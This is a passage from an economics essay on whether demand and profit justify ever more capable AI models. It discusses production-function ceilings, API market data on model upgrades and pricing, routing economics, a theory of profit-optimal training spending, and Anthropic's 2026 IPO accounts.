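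If P is the output of the physical sector and I the output of the intelligence sector, total output Y is

Y = [τP^ρ + (1 − τ)I^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Rho (ρ) has the same role as Jones's theta, and tau (τ) is the weight of the physical sector. Kording and Marinescu set rho at −0.67, which makes the two sectors complements, and tau at 0.2. They also try a rho of 0.25, which makes the sectors substitutes. The table shows what these values imply if both sectors start at 1 and only intelligence increases.

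| Intelligence output | Total output if the sectors are complements | Total output if they are substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 4.4 | 6.9 |
| 100 | 8.7 | 56 |
| 1,000 | 10.5 | 487 |
| No limit | 11.2 | No limit |

When intelligence and physical inputs are complements, total output can never exceed τ^(1/ρ) times physical output, however much intelligence there is, a limit Kording and Marinescu call intelligence saturation. If the inputs are substitutes, output has no such ceiling, because enough intelligence can make up for a lack of physical inputs.

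Wages follow a similar pattern in their simulations. When AI automates all intelligence work over five years and the amount of AI doubles every six months, wages rise quickly and then level off. When the sectors are substitutes and AI doubles every two years, wages fall before automation is complete, because remote services compete with the physical work that people still do. Wages then rise slowly without limit.

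Everyday cases suggest that the sectors are partly substitutes. A video call can replace a business trip, and a good simulation can replace some crash tests. But Kording and Marinescu point out that American school districts that taught online during the pandemic had significantly worse results. For the economy as a whole, the sectors seem more likely to be complements, since software can't replace food or housing.

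The height of the ceiling is very uncertain. Nobody has directly measured how easily intelligence replaces physical inputs, so Kording and Marinescu borrowed their value of rho from studies of how easily American manufacturers replace workers with machines. The comparison is loose because many factory workers do physical work, such as lifting and carrying. They chose tau to illustrate a path in which wages rise and then fall, rather than estimating it from data. They also test tau values of 0.1 and 0.35, which in the example above would put the ceiling at about 32 and 4.8 times the starting output. So there are good reasons to expect a ceiling, but we can't tell from the model whether far-superhuman AI would reach it soon or have a long way to go.

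The ceiling also rises in proportion to physical output, so doubling either the number of machines and physical workers or their productivity would double it. Kording and Marinescu hold physical capital fixed because it grows so slowly compared with AI. They cite estimates that the price of a given AI task halves about every six months, whereas the price of the average industrial robot took thirty years to fall from over $100,000 to about $20,000. Holding physical capital fixed is a reasonable simplification for a few years, but over several decades AI might design much better robots, or the self-reproducing factories that Hanson imagines.

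### Questions beyond the reach of ordinary workers

In both of these models, enough ordinary intelligence can replace better intelligence. In *Genius on Demand*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025) assume that it sometimes can't. They distinguish routine workers, who apply existing knowledge, from geniuses, who can work out something new. For example, a junior doctor who follows a standard procedure would count as a routine worker, while a specialist who explains a case that fits no known pattern would count as a genius.

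Agrawal and colleagues arrange questions along a line with one known answer in the middle. The further away a question is, the less the known answer reveals about it. If d is the distance, a routine worker's answer is worth

1 − d/q

up to the distance q, and nothing beyond it. A genius can answer any question in the range, but the cost rises with distance, so the answer is worth

1 − ηd²

where eta (η) measures how quickly new questions become expensive. The following figures use a q of 0.2 and an eta of 2, which are invented values. The furthest questions lie at a distance of 0.5.

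| Distance from the known answer | Routine worker | Genius | What the genius adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.48 |
| 0.20 | 0 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 0.40 | 0 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A genius adds most at the point where existing knowledge runs out. When geniuses are scarce, managers should assign them to questions at that point rather than to the most remote ones. If AI geniuses became plentiful, they could take over those questions, and human geniuses would move to the most remote ones, where their advantage over AI is greatest. Routine workers could eventually lose all their work if AI became nearly as efficient as a human genius.

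The model gives a clear reason to want more than ordinary ability. In the example, routine workers, however many there are, get only 20% of the value that perfect answers to every question would bring. An unlimited supply of geniuses gets 83%, so an even better system could add at most 17%. That figure is small mainly because the range stops at questions that a genius can still answer profitably. If the range extended further, a human genius would have nothing to offer beyond a distance of about 0.7, and a superhuman system could answer questions that nobody else could.

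The value of extra intelligence depends on how far real questions are from known answers. Most tax returns are close to a known answer, while a treatment for a disease that nobody understands may be far from one. Demand could also take time to develop, and Wladawsky-Berger (2026) writes that genius-level AI might exceed it in the short run. Wladawsky-Berger also reports that Agrawal and Gans, in a later essay, warn that AI solutions may look persuasive on paper but fail in practice because of poor data, governance or human factors.

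Garicano, in his comment on the model, explains that the work of preparing jobs for AI could hold back demand. Someone first has to specify the job, supply the data and arrange to check the result. Suppose this preparation costs $60 and a solution is worth $100. An AI system that succeeds half the time produces $50 of value on average, so nobody would prepare the job for it. A system that succeeds 70% of the time produces $70 on average, so the job becomes worth preparing. Greater ability can therefore create new demand, although making jobs cheaper to specify and check would have the same effect.

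In *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless*, Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026) raise the separate problem that less capable buyers may run out of money. In their trading model, a buyer's long-term benefit depends on how much of the money it spends comes back. With two traders, neither buys from the other in any stable outcome unless each can at least double what it gets for a dollar. With more traders, in some outcomes far more powerful AI agents contribute nothing to weaker ones. However, the traders never change how they divide their spending and care only about the very long run, so the model is a poor guide to what companies will buy over the next few years.

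### Ways round a bottleneck

The ceilings in Jones's model depend on the remaining human tasks staying as slow and expensive as they were. An intelligent enough system could make those tasks more productive without doing them itself. Suppose one in ten drugs that enter clinical trials works, and AI chooses candidates well enough to raise that to one in five. Each trial takes as long as before, but finding a successful drug takes half as many trials. If people became twice as productive at all their remaining tasks, the limit of 2.25 in Jones's formula would double to 4.5.

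Amodei expects the largest gains in biology to come from this kind of improvement. He estimates that more than half of progress in the field comes from perhaps one major discovery a year, often a new way to measure or alter living things. Examples include genome sequencing and the gene-editing technique CRISPR. Such methods let biologists get data they couldn't get before, which eases two of the limits he identifies, missing data and complexity. He thinks these discoveries could come at least ten times as often if there were many more talented, creative researchers.

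One of his reasons is that the same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests skill rather than luck. Another is that many could have come earlier. Scientists had known about CRISPR as part of the immune system of bacteria since the 1980s, but it took them another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Successful projects have also often been small and poorly funded, so money can't have been the main constraint. Finally, many of the discoveries don't depend on one another, so researchers could pursue them at the same time.

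This is a plausible case that talent is scarce in biology, but it is less clear that biologists need talent beyond the human range. Amodei argues that progress would speed up with many more researchers like the ones who make these discoveries now. Copies of an AI system as good as the best living biologists would provide them. Far-superhuman AI would be necessary only for discoveries that no number of such biologists could make.

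Amodei also expects AI to do a very broad range of work, as a virtual biologist that designs experiments, directs laboratory robots and invents new methods. AI that only analysed other people's data would leave most of the process as slow as it is now. Jones and Amodei therefore agree more than you would think from their numbers, because Jones calculates how little AI can achieve if it does only some of the work, while Amodei describes what might happen if it did nearly all of it.

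Working around a bottleneck also takes time. Regulators won't trust a new laboratory method until it has been tested against the old one, and building a new particle accelerator means digging tunnels and making magnets. More complete changes may take longer to benefit anyone. A company deciding whether to pay for a stronger model this year may therefore give more weight to the low short-run return than to the high long-run one.

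### What differences between people can show

Comparing people of different intelligence may be one way to measure what more of it is worth. Kording and Marinescu cite a study of earnings which found that cognitive ability stops rising near the top of the pay scale and is slightly lower among the highest earners. They also cite the psychologist Lewis Terman, who followed children with IQs above 140 and found that they were reasonably successful but that few achieved anything extraordinary. He had left out two future Nobel Prize winners because their scores were too low.

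These findings show that a high score isn't enough for success, which fits the view that other inputs matter, but they don't show that ability stops being useful. Very able people may choose to become mathematicians instead of bankers, and luck or inheritance may explain much of the difference between a large income and an enormous one. The two Nobel Prize winners can even support the opposite conclusion. If the test missed what made them exceptional, we can't use it to measure how much that quality is worth.

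Amodei's observation that a few biologists make several major discoveries has a similar weakness. Their success may reflect exceptional ability, but a first discovery also brings money, equipment and talented students, which make a second more likely. A better test would compare scientists who had the same resources but differed in ability.

Even a perfect comparison between people would cover only the human range. People all think at roughly the same speed, have one body each and sleep for a third of the day. Nobody has observed what happens when one mind can read an entire scientific literature, or when a successful researcher can be copied a thousand times. Comparing people can show whether a job rewards the best human over an average one, which is useful for judging modestly superhuman AI, but it is much less informative about systems that differ from every human in several ways at once.

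Evidence about whole economies avoids some of these problems. Kording and Marinescu note that computers and communications technology added at most about one percentage point to annual growth, even at their peak in the 1990s and 2000s. They also cite a survey from late 2024 in which AI saved American workers 1.4% of their time on average. The growth figure supports Jones's point about machines that are far superhuman at a few tasks. The survey is out of date, because the systems people used in 2024 were much less capable than today's.

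The longest record of returns to intelligence comes from research productivity. The number of researchers has risen for decades while each one has contributed less to economic growth, which Kording and Marinescu take as a sign that those returns diminish. But the increase was mainly in the number of researchers, not in the ability of the best ones. The decline is therefore at least as much reason to doubt that a million human-level copies would transform science as to doubt that a single, more intelligent system would. If each researcher contributes less because the remaining problems are harder, greater ability may be what researchers lack.

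## What buyers pay for in the market for AI models

To see whether companies want stronger AI, we can look at what they do when the level of ability they already use gets cheaper. Those satisfied with that level will keep it and save the money, while those who want more will spend the savings on a better model. In 2025, buyers as a group moved to much better models, though most of their use was still of models well below the best.

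### Buyers moved up as prices fell

In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) studied businesses that buy AI through an API, which lets a company's software send text to a model and receive a reply. Most of their data come from OpenRouter, a marketplace that offers hundreds of models through a single connection and handled over 100 trillion tokens in 2025. Its customers are mainly app developers, many of them at startups. The economists also used records from Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, to include more established firms. Neither source covers ChatGPT subscriptions or models that companies run on their own computers.

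Demirer and colleagues measured ability with an index from the company Artificial Analysis, which combines eight benchmarks in areas such as science, mathematics and programming into a score between 0 and 1. GPT-4 scored 0.24, and the best model available in December 2025 scored above 0.7. They warn that equal gains on the index may not be equally useful, the problem Lewis described with all such scores.

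The price of models at a given score fell sharply, and within two years the cheapest model as good as GPT-4 cost about a thousandth as much. But the average price that customers paid barely changed during 2025, staying near $1 per million tokens of input (the text a customer sends) and between about $2 and $4 per million tokens of output. Customers were buying better models for roughly the same price. Half of all tokens went through models that scored at least 0.30 in January and at least 0.44 by the end of the year.

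The 2026 version of Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis's study in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* uses only OpenRouter's data and shows the same rise in the median. In *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, the blogger asator quotes the study's conclusion that firms are upgrading as prices fall, not just buying the same intelligence for less.

GPT-4 was the best model in the world for about a year, yet by January 2025 better models were processing most tokens. Customers could have cut their bills to almost nothing by using models only as capable as GPT-4, but most didn't. This is good evidence that buyers want better models even when they already have a useful one.

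Part of the increase came from a change in what people use AI for. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) reports that programming grew from about 11% of OpenRouter's tokens in early 2025 to more than 50% by November, and programmers use better models than most customers. If the models used for programming had averaged 0.51 all year, as they did at the end, and those used for everything else had averaged 0.40, the growth of programming alone would have raised the overall average by about 0.04. Most of the 0.14 increase would still have come from people upgrading for the same kind of work.

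Upgrading doesn't show that extra ability is worth a lot, though. Suppose a better model makes a buyer's results worth $2 more per million tokens. She won't upgrade while the model costs $5 more than her current one, but she will once the difference drops to $1. We can infer from her upgrade only that the extra value is greater than $1, so a developer that needs to charge $5 more for its next model still has no reason to expect her to pay.

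Many upgrades cost buyers nothing extra. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by nearly as much as use of the new model rose, while rival models lost little. Anthropic then priced the next version, Claude 4 Sonnet, almost the same as 3.7. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast and cheap model that was not among the most able, seemed to bring in new use instead of replacing other models. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don’t Tell Us* also notes that new models rarely take their customers from other companies. Better models may therefore do more to keep a developer's customers than to win customers from its rivals.

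### Uses that need less than the best

In December 2025, models that scored 0.6 or less processed about 90% of tokens, although higher-scoring ones were available. The average score was 0.51 for programming and 0.47 for science, but 0.37 for trivia and 0.32 for translation. Demirer and colleagues conclude that in many uses, the extra ability of frontier models doesn't appear to justify their higher price.

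On average, each extra 0.01 on the index goes with a price about 4% higher, so a model that scores 0.70 costs about 2.8 times as much as one that scores 0.44. But the prices of two models with the same score can differ by a factor of up to a hundred. Open models, which anyone can download and run, cost about 90% less than closed models with the same score. Even so, they accounted for only about a quarter of the tokens in December 2025. Buyers may have been paying for abilities that the index doesn't measure, or for privacy, customer support or a familiar brand.

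Translation is the clearest case of customers who seem to have models that are good enough. On OpenRouter, they paid an average of $0.17 per million input tokens, compared with $1.40 for work on search engine rankings. They mostly choose models much cheaper than the superb translation system that Drexler imagined.

Role-play, in which users chat with fictional characters or play out stories, also relies on models with much lower scores. However, the index tests skills such as mathematics and programming, which matter little in a story. Aubakirova and colleagues also point out that open models often have weaker content filters, which makes them attractive for fantasy and adult fiction. Someone who wants a character to stay consistent for months may still be very hard to please. The use of low-scoring models therefore shows that role-play users don't need better mathematics or programming,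 but not that they are satisfied with the models they have.

Users paid $0.16 per million input tokens for legal work, even less than for translation, which is more surprising because mistakes in law can be expensive. They may be using cheap models to sort through thousands of documents and leaving the important arguments to lawyers. If so, the low price doesn't count against the earlier example of the rival litigants, who would be buying a different service.

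Aubakirova and colleagues, who work at OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, give more detail on what customers pay for individual models. OpenRouter charges a fee of about 5% on what customers spend, so it benefits if developers think they need many different models. Its figures for prices and use are still informative because they record what customers did.

| Model | Developer | Price paid per million tokens | Use compared with Gemini 2.0 Flash |
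|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Google | $0.15 | 1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | $1.96 | 1.5 times |
| GPT-5 Pro | OpenAI | $34.97 | about 1/1,800 |

Customers used Claude 3.7 Sonnet more than Gemini 2.0 Flash even though it cost 13 times as much, so many of them were willing to pay for quality. Very few used GPT-5 Pro, which cost 18 times as much as Sonnet. GPT-5 Pro's recent release would have kept its total usage low, but can hardly explain a gap this large. Sonnet is Anthropic's second tier, below its more expensive Opus models. Customers who care about quality may therefore most often choose a very good model rather than the best one on sale.

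Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that demand for ability comes mainly from jobs that no earlier model could do. They call this the glass slipper effect, because customers try each new model on an unsolved problem until one fits, then stay with it. About 40% of the customers who started using Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 were still using it five months later, a much higher share than among those who started later. If they are right, a job stops creating demand for more ability once a model can do it, and future demand depends on how many valuable jobs remain unsolved.

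But the 40% includes anyone who came back at all, even if they had moved most of their work to another model. According to Demirer and colleagues, none of the ten most popular models of December 2025 had been on the market that February. Most use therefore moved to newer models within a year, including use for jobs that older models could already do.

Buyers may also need time to find uses for what AI models can already do. According to a passage from the journal version of the Demirer study, which appears in asator's *KI ist anders*, applications built on these models are still at an early stage in most industries. An insurance company can't benefit from a highly capable model until someone connects it to the company's claims and records. Low demand for the best models in 2025 could therefore reflect missing software as well as tasks that need little intelligence.

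### What happens to spending when prices fall

Price elasticity measures how strongly buyers respond to a change in price. If the elasticity is e, and we ignore the minus sign that economists usually put in front of it, the quantity Q that people buy at price p is

Q = A × p^(−e)

where A is a constant for the size of the market. Total spending is p × Q, or A × p^(1−e). When e is exactly one, a lower price leaves spending unchanged, because people buy just enough extra to make up for it. The table shows what happens if the price of tokens drops to a tenth of its old level.

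| Elasticity | Tokens bought | Total spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 times as many | falls by 68% |
| 1 | 10 times as many | no change |
| 1.11 | 12.9 times as many | rises by 29% |
| 2 | 100 times as many | 10 times as much |

If elasticity is well above one, a developer can increase its revenue by cutting the price of its current model, without making it smarter. If elasticity is below one, lower token prices reduce total spending, and competition may force prices down anyway. The developer then needs to offer something people will pay more for, most obviously a better model. Buyers who respond weakly to price can therefore give developers a stronger reason to make their models more capable.

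Demirer and colleagues estimate a price elasticity of demand of 1.11 for companies that sell access to the same open model. Much of the response to a cheaper supplier comes from customers who would have bought the same tokens elsewhere. The elasticity for the whole market must be smaller, so the economists doubt that cheaper tokens raise total spending in the short run. The 1.11 estimate is also imprecise, with a plausible range of roughly 0.7 to 1.5. Some of the switching between suppliers may come from OpenRouter's software, which picks a supplier partly by price when customers don't choose one.

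Aubakirova and colleagues get a far lower figure by comparing different models. They find that a 10% lower price goes with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use, which they take as a sign that buyers care little about price. That conclusion is unreliable because expensive models are usually better, and people use them more for that reason. Demirer and colleagues get an estimate of 0.55 when they ignore differences in quality between models, but it rises to 1.08 when they compare prices for the same model.

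The response could be much stronger over several years, because companies need time to redesign their work around cheap AI. After early 2024, the average OpenRouter request grew from about 1,500 input tokens to over 6,000, and from about 150 output tokens to 400. Customers were giving AI more material with each request, especially in programming. At $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens, the cost of a request would have risen from about 0.2 cents to 0.7 cents.

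Total spending is growing too, even as prices fall. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta (2026) reports that firms spent $1,358 per employee on AI in 2025 and expected to spend $2,068 in 2026. We can't calculate an elasticity from these figures, because models improved and more firms learned to use them over the same period.

### Sending easy requests to cheap models

Customers can use routing software, which sends each request to the cheapest model likely to handle it well and keeps the expensive model for hard requests. But on Azure in mid-2025, about half of firms used only one model in a given month, and most of the others did over 90% of their work on one. Many firms were probably paying for more ability than their easy requests needed.

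Elbakoury, Shah and Sharma (2026), in *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction*, calculate how much they could save. If the expensive model costs ρ (rho) times as much per request as the cheap one, and a fraction φ (phi) of requests go to it, the bill shrinks by a factor of

ρ / (φρ + 1 − φ)

The price ratio of 25 comes from invented prices meant to be typical of September 2026. The last column follows from the same figures.

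| Requests sent to the expensive model | Reduction in the bill | Expensive model's share of remaining spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 16.9 times | 34% |
| 5% | 11.4 times | 57% |
| 10% | 7.4 times | 74% |
| 50% | 1.9 times | 96% |

Routing easy requests to cheaper models would greatly reduce what customers spend on top models, but top models would still account for a large share of the remaining spending. If one request in twenty needs the expensive model, that model accounts for more than half of the spending. Hard requests are also often longer. If 2% of requests go to the expensive model and each uses 100 times as many tokens as an easy one, routing cuts the bill by a factor of only 1.5, and the expensive model accounts for 98% of what is left. A developer's incentive to improve its best model depends on how much people pay for hard work, so it can be strong even when nearly all requests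 are easy.

The software also has to recognise which requests are hard. Suppose the cheap model is right 90% of the time, the expensive one is right 99% of the time, and the customer needs 98%. If the software can't tell which requests the cheap model will get wrong, it has to send 89% of them to the expensive model, which saves only about 11%. The length of a request is a poor guide to its difficulty, since "Is this contract valid?" is short but may need an expert.

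Another method is to try the cheap model first and use the expensive one only if the answer fails a check. This can work well for code, because a computer can run tests on it. It is riskier when the check is superficial, such as when software confirms that an invoice total is a number but not that it is the right one. A good average can also hide serious failures. Elbakoury and colleagues give the example of a cheap model that is right 99% of the time but makes all its mistakes on one kind of question about drug interactions. That model isn't good enough for a hospital that asks those questions, however cheap it is.

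### Prices and choices in 2026

Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, finds that cheap models halve in price about every 1.1 years and mid-priced models about every 1.6 years, while the most expensive models show no steady price decline. But Du includes a model in the most expensive group only while it costs more than $5 per million input tokens, which limits how far the group's average can fall. The estimates for all three groups also come from only 62 price records.

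Prices for individual top models, however, have fallen. According to Du, GPT-4 cost $30 per million input tokens when it came out in March 2023. By mid-2026, Simple Model's *Not surprisingly the cheap AI models are starting to win favor* gives a price of $5 for both OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus. LightSource's *Rent the model own the evals*, a July 2026 post by a software vendor, notes that the older Claude Opus 4 still costs $15, three times as much as its successor. Anthropic therefore improved its top model while cutting the price.

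OpenAI has also added a premium reasoning model, which does more computation before it answers. LightSource reports that it costs $180 per million output tokens. That is about 640 times the price of V4 Flash, a cheap model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. OpenAI evidently expects some customers to pay far more than the usual price for better answers. The list price doesn't show how many do, and GPT-5 Pro had very few users on OpenRouter in 2025.

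Use of cheaper models has grown quickly. A Simple Model cites a report that open models' share of tokens on a service for comparing AI models rose from 34% in January 2026 to about 65% in June. Their share of spending could be much smaller, so the increase is limited evidence that buyers are satisfied with "good enough" models. If open models cost a tenth as much per token as closed ones, 65% of the tokens would account for only about 16% of spending.

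The article also argues that the best model is now 6% more capable than one at the 90th percentile, a difference it calls almost invisible. That percentage means little because the scale has no natural zero. A small difference in score can also determine whether a model finishes a long task or fails halfway through. Still, customers who moved to cheaper models evidently found that the difference wasn't worth the price for much of their work.

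The investor Tunguz describes a test by Harvey, a company that makes AI for lawyers. Harvey gave Kimi 2.6, an open model, extra training on legal work and compared it on 100 tasks with Claude Opus, a stronger general model. Kimi met every requirement on 15% of the tasks and Opus on 14%, but Kimi cost $84 and Opus cost $954.

Tunguz concludes that buyers spend their savings on more intelligence. His evidence from Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, shows only that the company's costs stayed flat while its token use grew exponentially. More tokens could mean better results or more of the same work. We would expect spending to stay flat as prices fall if the price elasticity of demand were about one.

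Harvey's results also don't show that current models are good enough for lawyers. Each model missed at least one requirement on about 85% of the tasks, and the cheaper one won because it performed slightly better and cost much less. A model that passed 90% of the tasks would probably find many buyers even at the price of Opus, which would be evidence of demand for AI that works as well as a good lawyer. Nobody knows yet how much more those buyers would pay for AI far better than any lawyer, because no developer has such a model to sell.

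## When training a stronger model pays its developer

A developer can't find out what lawyers would pay for a stronger model until it has trained one. Training is the expensive part, so the developer must first weigh that cost against future sales, which depend on how good the model turns out to be and how soon rivals match it.

### A cost paid once

As *AI and the Economy* (2026) explains, a developer spends heavily before an AI model is ready and can then serve each extra customer cheaply. If training costs F, customers buy N units, and each unit costs c to produce, the average cost of a unit is

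F/N + c

Suppose a model costs $2 billion to train and $1 to run for each batch of a million tokens. If customers buy 500 million batches, each costs the developer $5 on average. If they buy 5 billion, the average drops to $1.40.

The extra revenue from a stronger model grows with the developer's sales, while the cost of training it stays the same. Suppose a better model would cost another $2 billion to train, and customers would pay 50 cents more per batch for it. A developer that sells 5 billion batches would take in an extra $2.5 billion and should train the model, while one that sells 500 million would take in only an extra $250 million and shouldn't. A growing market can therefore make a stronger model profitable even if no customer values it more than before. The fixed training cost also favours large developers, and *AI and the Economy* predicts that industries that rely on AI will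 become more concentrated.

However, each step in quality takes several times as much computing as the last. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) cites an April 2024 statement by Amodei that training a frontier model then cost about $100 million. He said that models already in development would cost about $1 billion, and he expected $5 billion to $10 billion by 2025 or 2026. In an academic estimate from the same period, training costs grew 2.4-fold a year. Costs can't rise like that for long unless revenue from better models rises too.

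### Hao and Merrill's theory

Hao and Merrill (2026), in *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs*, work out how large a language model a developer should train to make the most profit. They assume that each potential customer has a minimum quality below which a model is useless. A law firm might pay nothing for a model that often misreads contracts, but a good deal for one that rarely does. A better model wins customers with higher minimums, and a parameter called gamma (γ) determines how many such customers there are. If q is quality, demand rises with

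f(q) = (1 − q^(−γ)) / γ

or with the natural logarithm of q when γ is zero. The table shows how much each doubling of quality adds to f.

| γ | Quality from 1 to 2 | From 2 to 4 | From 4 to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| −0.77 | 0.92 | 1.56 | 2.66 |
| −1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

When γ is 0, each doubling of quality adds the same amount of demand. When it is −1, each doubling adds twice as much as the one before, so demand rises linearly with quality. Hao and Merrill treat 0 as a reasonable but significantly uncertain default, and −1 as the most generous case.

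The price of a token also depends on how many the developer sells. If it sells t tokens, the price is

p = ωf(q) − δt

where omega (ω) is the strength of demand and delta (δ) is how far the price has to drop to sell one more token.

Quality depends on the number of parameters, n, which are the adjustable values inside the model, and on the number of tokens of training text, d:

q = min(an^α, bd^α)

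Here a and b measure how efficient the training methods are. As in the formula for cooks and ovens, extra parameters are useless without extra text. Hao and Merrill take alpha (α) to be about 0.3, based on measurements of real models. Doubling quality then takes ten times the parameters and ten times the text. The computing needed for training is proportional to n × d, so it grows to about a hundred times as much. Each token also costs ten times as much to produce once the model is in use.

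Putting these together, and writing E for the amount of computing that a dollar buys, the developer's profit is

t × (ωf(q) − δt) − (6nd + 2nt)/E

Whether a stronger model pays its developer depends on the revenue it brings in and the cost of training and running it. The developer should keep making the model larger until the next increase would cost more than it brings in.

That point always comes. Even when γ is −1, using ten times as much computing for training only about doubles revenue, as in the slower of the two earlier illustrations of Altman's claim about value. In this theory, the most profitable amount of training grows over time only because computing gets cheaper and training methods improve.

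### How fast training spending should grow

If a dollar buys twice as much computing, the developer can train a larger model for the same money. Whether it should also spend more depends on γ. Hao and Merrill derive upper limits on the most profitable level of spending, which grow in proportion to

E^((1 − αγ)/(1 + αγ))

When computing per dollar doubles, spending should at most double if γ is 0, and at most triple if γ is −0.77.

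These limits are generous, and Hao and Merrill say they could probably be tightened. For a large model with γ below zero, revenue grows roughly in proportion to n^(−2αγ) and the cost of training in proportion to n²/E. Setting the extra revenue from a slightly larger model equal to its extra cost gives spending in proportion to

E^(−αγ/(1 + αγ))

This produces much smaller increases.

| γ | Upper limit when computing per dollar doubles | Direct solution for a large model |
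|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 times | almost no change |
| −0.77 | 3.0 times | 1.2 times |
| −1 | 3.6 times | 1.3 times |

Hao and Merrill then compare the theory with estimates from Epoch AI. Each year, the computing used to train frontier models has grown fivefold, computing per dollar 1.37-fold, and the efficiency of training methods threefold. With γ at 0, their upper limit on growth in training computing is 4.11-fold a year, so they conclude that developers are increasing training too fast to maximise profit. The fivefold growth would be profitable only if γ were about −0.77, which means that customers' willingness to pay hardly diminishes as quality improves.

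This comparison mixes two units, because the limit of 4.11 is in dollars and the fivefold growth is in computing. Since each dollar bought more computing every year, spending grew only about 3.65-fold a year, which is below the limit. But solving directly for the most profitable level of spending gives nearly the same conclusion. With γ at 0, that level would hardly grow, and 3.65-fold growth would be the most profitable only if γ were about −0.82. Even for the older estimate of 2.4-fold growth a year, γ would have to be about −0.6.

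Hao and Merrill cite the AI researcher Tim Dettmers, who expects physical limits to stop progress in hardware. If that happened, fivefold growth would be harder still to justify, because it would exceed even Hao and Merrill's most generous limit of about 4.7-fold.

A shortage of training text would change the result more. If a developer has used all the text it can get, a larger model has nothing more to learn from, so the amount of text, D, determines the best model size. The most profitable level of spending is then proportional to D²/E, where E is the amount of computing per dollar. Doubling the text would justify four times the spending, but doubling E would halve the spending because the same training would cost half as much. Developers can partly avoid this limit in mathematics and programming, where a model can learn from its own attempts after a computer has checked them.

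The theory covers only how fast training spending should grow from here, not whether it is too high today. It also holds market size fixed. If the number of customers tripled for reasons unrelated to quality, the most profitable level of training spending would triple too when γ is 0. And Hao and Merrill assume a monopolist, which can lose customers by raising its price but not to a rival with a better model.

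### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic's prospectus for selling shares to the public, filed on 26 October 2026, gives the first detailed look at its finances. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* lists the financial results.

| Period | Revenue | Operating loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million | $551 million |
| 2024 | $386 million | $2.98 billion |
| 2025 | $4.59 billion | $8.06 billion |
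| First half of 2026 | $16.29 billion | $693 million |

*Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) also reports a net loss of $80.7 billion for the half-year. Most of the loss is an accounting charge that arose because the company became more valuable, so we can't judge from it whether the models earn back what they cost. Accountants normally audit the yearly figures in an American prospectus, but not half-year figures like this one.

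Anthropic's use of computing is more informative. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that the company spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, including only $2.38 billion on serving customers. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.93 billion went on training, research and internal use. Anthropic kept about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after serving costs, and 66 cents after also paying for marketing and resellers' fees.

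Those 66 cents add up to about $10.7 billion in six months. According to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings*, which describes a draft of the prospectus, Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on computing in 2025. At the current rate, customers pay enough to cover that computing, including the training, in about four months. The comparison leaves out salaries and other research costs, but it is good evidence that earlier improvements in quality paid off.

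It doesn't show that the next, larger step will pay. Anthropic's revenue grew 14-fold in a year, much faster than training spending has grown, but it is hard to tell how much of this came from better models. Some new customers may have only just found a use for AI, and others may have switched from a rival. If customer numbers grew for these reasons, Anthropic's spending could be profitable with γ at 0, but only while that growth continued.

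Anthropic's revenue growth has already slowed. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* gives second-quarter revenue of $11.6 billion, about two and a half times the first quarter's, and an operating profit of close to $1 billion. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi cites a Bloomberg report that third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, up 45% from the second quarter. According to the same report, the adjusted operating margin, which excludes the cost of paying employees in shares, fell from 19% to 11%. The third-quarter figures are unaudited and don't come from full accounts.

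Anthropic is planning for much more growth. Tom's Hardware puts the company's contracts for future computing at roughly $800 billion, while Reuters found $518 billion of planned obligations in the earlier draft. The five largest deals would cost an average of $103 billion a year once fully delivered. Computing costs were 55% of revenue in the first half of 2026. To keep them at that share, Anthropic would need about $187 billion in annual revenue, nearly three times its third-quarter pace.

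The contracts don't commit Anthropic to training stronger models. It uses the same chips for training and for serving customers, so if a larger model looked unprofitable, it could use more of them to sell access to its existing models. According to OnlyCFO in *Anthropic's S-1*, Anthropic's own capital spending was only $482 million for the half-year, so the companies that build the data centres carry part of the risk. But once Anthropic has to pay for the chips whether it uses them or not, training on any that customers don't need adds almost no cost.

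### How long a lead earns money

A developer earns most from a better model while nobody else has one as good. Epoch AI calculates that GPT-4 had the highest score on its capabilities index for 352 days. Between February 2024 and June 2026, 17 other models took the lead and kept it for a median of about seven weeks. Epoch counts any higher score as a change of leader, so some models lost the lead to rivals that were not noticeably better to customers.

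Open models set a clearer limit because they are so cheap. From January to May 2026, the best open models were on average four months behind the best closed ones, according to Epoch AI. This estimate counts an open model as having caught up when the closed model is no longer significantly better. If the open model has to score higher, the lag is six months. Epoch's earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months. The true gap may be larger, because open models tend to do worse on tests that their developers can't see in advance, and leading companies don't always release their best models.

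*The End of the Foundation Model Era* argues that open models have eliminated much of the return on training. Its main example is DeepSeek's R1, which matched or exceeded OpenAI's o1 at a reported training cost of under $6 million. Such figures usually leave out failed experiments and earlier research, so they understate the cost of catching up. Even so, a follower can save a lot of money by copying methods that the leader had to discover.

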